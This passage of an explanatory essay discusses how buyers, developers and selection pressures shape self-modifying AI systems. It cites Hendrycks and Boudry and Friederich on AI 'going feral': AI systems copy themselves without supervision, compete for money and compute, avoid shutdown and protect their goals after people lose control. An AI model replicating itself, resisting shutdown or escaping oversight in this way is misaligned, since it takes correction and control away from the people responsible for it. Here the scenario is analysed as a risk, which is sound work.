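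Buyers have some influence toward more careful checking. A business can ask a developer how it checks AI-written changes and refuse to buy if the answer is poor. But testing a model is much easier than inspecting the process that produced it, and a developer whose latest model is clearly the best can afford to lose a few cautious customers.

### When buyers would stop mattering

Buyers could lose their influence gradually. An insurer might let an AI agent choose its suppliers, first for office software and later for the AI that handles claims. If the purchasing agent judged products by speed and price, vendors would compete on those, whatever the insurer's managers cared about. The managers could still overrule the agent, but Hendrycks expects companies to drop this kind of oversight once it seems unnecessary.

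A developer might also come to earn more by using its best systems than by selling them. If an AI system could design valuable drugs or run a profitable investment fund, its developer could keep it in-house and let it modify itself as much as it saw fit to allow. Customers would see only the drugs or the returns, so they would not be choosing between a fixed system and a changing one. Regulators, investors and the developer's own staff could still object to the self-modification.

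In the extreme case, which Boudry and Friederich call going feral, an AI system would copy itself without human supervision and compete with other systems for money and computing time. It would no longer depend on anyone deciding to buy it. Copies that were better at getting resources and avoiding shutdown would become more common. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could then produce dangerous, power-seeking systems.

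They add that very intelligent systems might not leave their development to blind selection. Such systems could plan their own changes, as breeders do, but by their own standards. An AI that protected its goals might then remain a fixed-goal system long after people had lost control of it, so stable goals would not be reassuring if they were the wrong ones.

A self-modifying claims agent is far from this, because even if it rewrites its checklist every night, it runs on computers that someone else pays for, and the insurer can cancel the contract. The right to cancel helps much less if the insurer can no longer process claims without the agent. A buyer that wants its preferences to count therefore needs a working alternative, such as an older snapshot of the agent or staff who still know how to handle claims.
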